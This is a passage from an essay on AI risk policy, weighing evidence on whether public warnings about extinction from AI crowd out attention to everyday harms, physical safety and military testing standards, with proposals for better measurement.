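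The experiments measured attitudes just after people read five headlines, not after years of such coverage. They covered harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and did not directly test concern about forklifts or robotaxis. Most importantly, the participants did not set budgets, draft laws or assign inspectors' work, and a minister who worries equally about two dangers may still have the staff to deal with only one.

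Evidence about policy is thinner and mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI came in October 2023, after months of publicity about extinction, and it also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Yet at the British AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk were on subjects linked to existential danger. Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, has since said publicly that he was wrong. He thinks campaigners on the two kinds of risk have often helped each other's causes, though they are reluctant to work together, and cites the executive order as an example.

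### Which warnings move people to act

If talk of extinction did capture the public's attention, it should move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the person picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.

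Messages about jobs did best overall, and those about children were the most consistent. Existential risk came last, ranking worst or second-worst among most groups and only fourth even among 18- to 24-year-olds.

The result makes it less likely that concern about extinction is crowding other AI problems out of the public's mind. It doesn't settle the question, because people had to choose one of four messages each time, even if they cared about all four. The test also had no message about vehicles or machinery, so nobody knows whether a story about a child and a robotaxi would have beaten one about jobs.

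Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign organisations and take catastrophic risk seriously. Their finding is inconvenient for their own side, so bias towards it is less likely. A survey today might produce a different result, however. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios.

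Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on everyday harms and using the momentum to win rules that also cover catastrophes, such as testing before release, independent audits and liability for developers. A regulator that could audit a chatbot for its effect on teenagers would have some of the staff and legal powers it needed to audit a more dangerous model, so the two causes would partly share resources. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that the momentum could instead produce only a shallow fix, such as an age limit on chatbots.

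### Do such warnings loosen safety standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West make a more serious charge than distraction. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations use talk of existential risk and of an arms race with China to justify adopting AI quickly in defence and infrastructure, under weaker safety thresholds than before. They expect the damage to spread to areas such as energy and policing, because military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones. Surveys of public opinion cannot test this argument, because officials make these decisions.

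Their evidence is documents and examples. The US Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate large AI models for military use. Khlaaf and Myers West say it tested general capabilities instead of following established safety practice. The department then replaced it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" and published few details of its testing methods. The US Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses, and had not recommended them for operational use.

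Khlaaf and Myers West also quote a speech in which Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The speech is good evidence that competition can push safety aside, but poor evidence against talk of extinction, since Vance was dismissing such fears. Their answer is that AI developers stretched "safety" to cover speculative scenarios, which made the word easy to mock and harmed ordinary engineering safety too. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the speech alone whether Vance would have spoken differently had the word kept its older meaning.

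The paper does not compare any standard, budget or law before and after talk of extinction spread. It also treats existential risk and the arms race as one cause, although people who fear extinction may want to slow AI development, as Russell does, while those who fear China usually want to speed it up. The two fears combine only in the argument that a responsible country must build dangerous AI before an irresponsible one does.

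The record is mixed in the areas where physical safety matters most. The American order to license reactors within 18 months puts pressure on safety analysis, but its critics link it to the AI industry's demand for electricity, not to fear of extinction. In the years when warnings about extinction were most prominent, the European Union tightened its rules for machinery that learns, and the United Nations adopted its first global rules for driverless vehicles.

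Better data could settle whether fear of AI catastrophe distracts from physical safety. The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, defines levels of acceptable risk, so researchers could count how often officials accepted a high risk for AI systems and for conventional ones, before and after 2023. A rise for AI alone would support the charge of distraction. To find out whether fear of extinction or concern about competition was responsible, researchers could record the reasons that officials and legislators gave for each exemption or change in the law.

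Showing that concern about AI catastrophe diverts money from physical safety would also require comparing budgets across agencies. Suppose a government cuts its machinery inspectorate from 100 people to 80 in the same year that it opens an institute for advanced AI with a staff of 100. If the fire and food inspectorates also lost a fifth of their staff, the cause is more likely a general cut than the new institute, and the government would probably have cut the machinery posts even if nobody had mentioned extinction.
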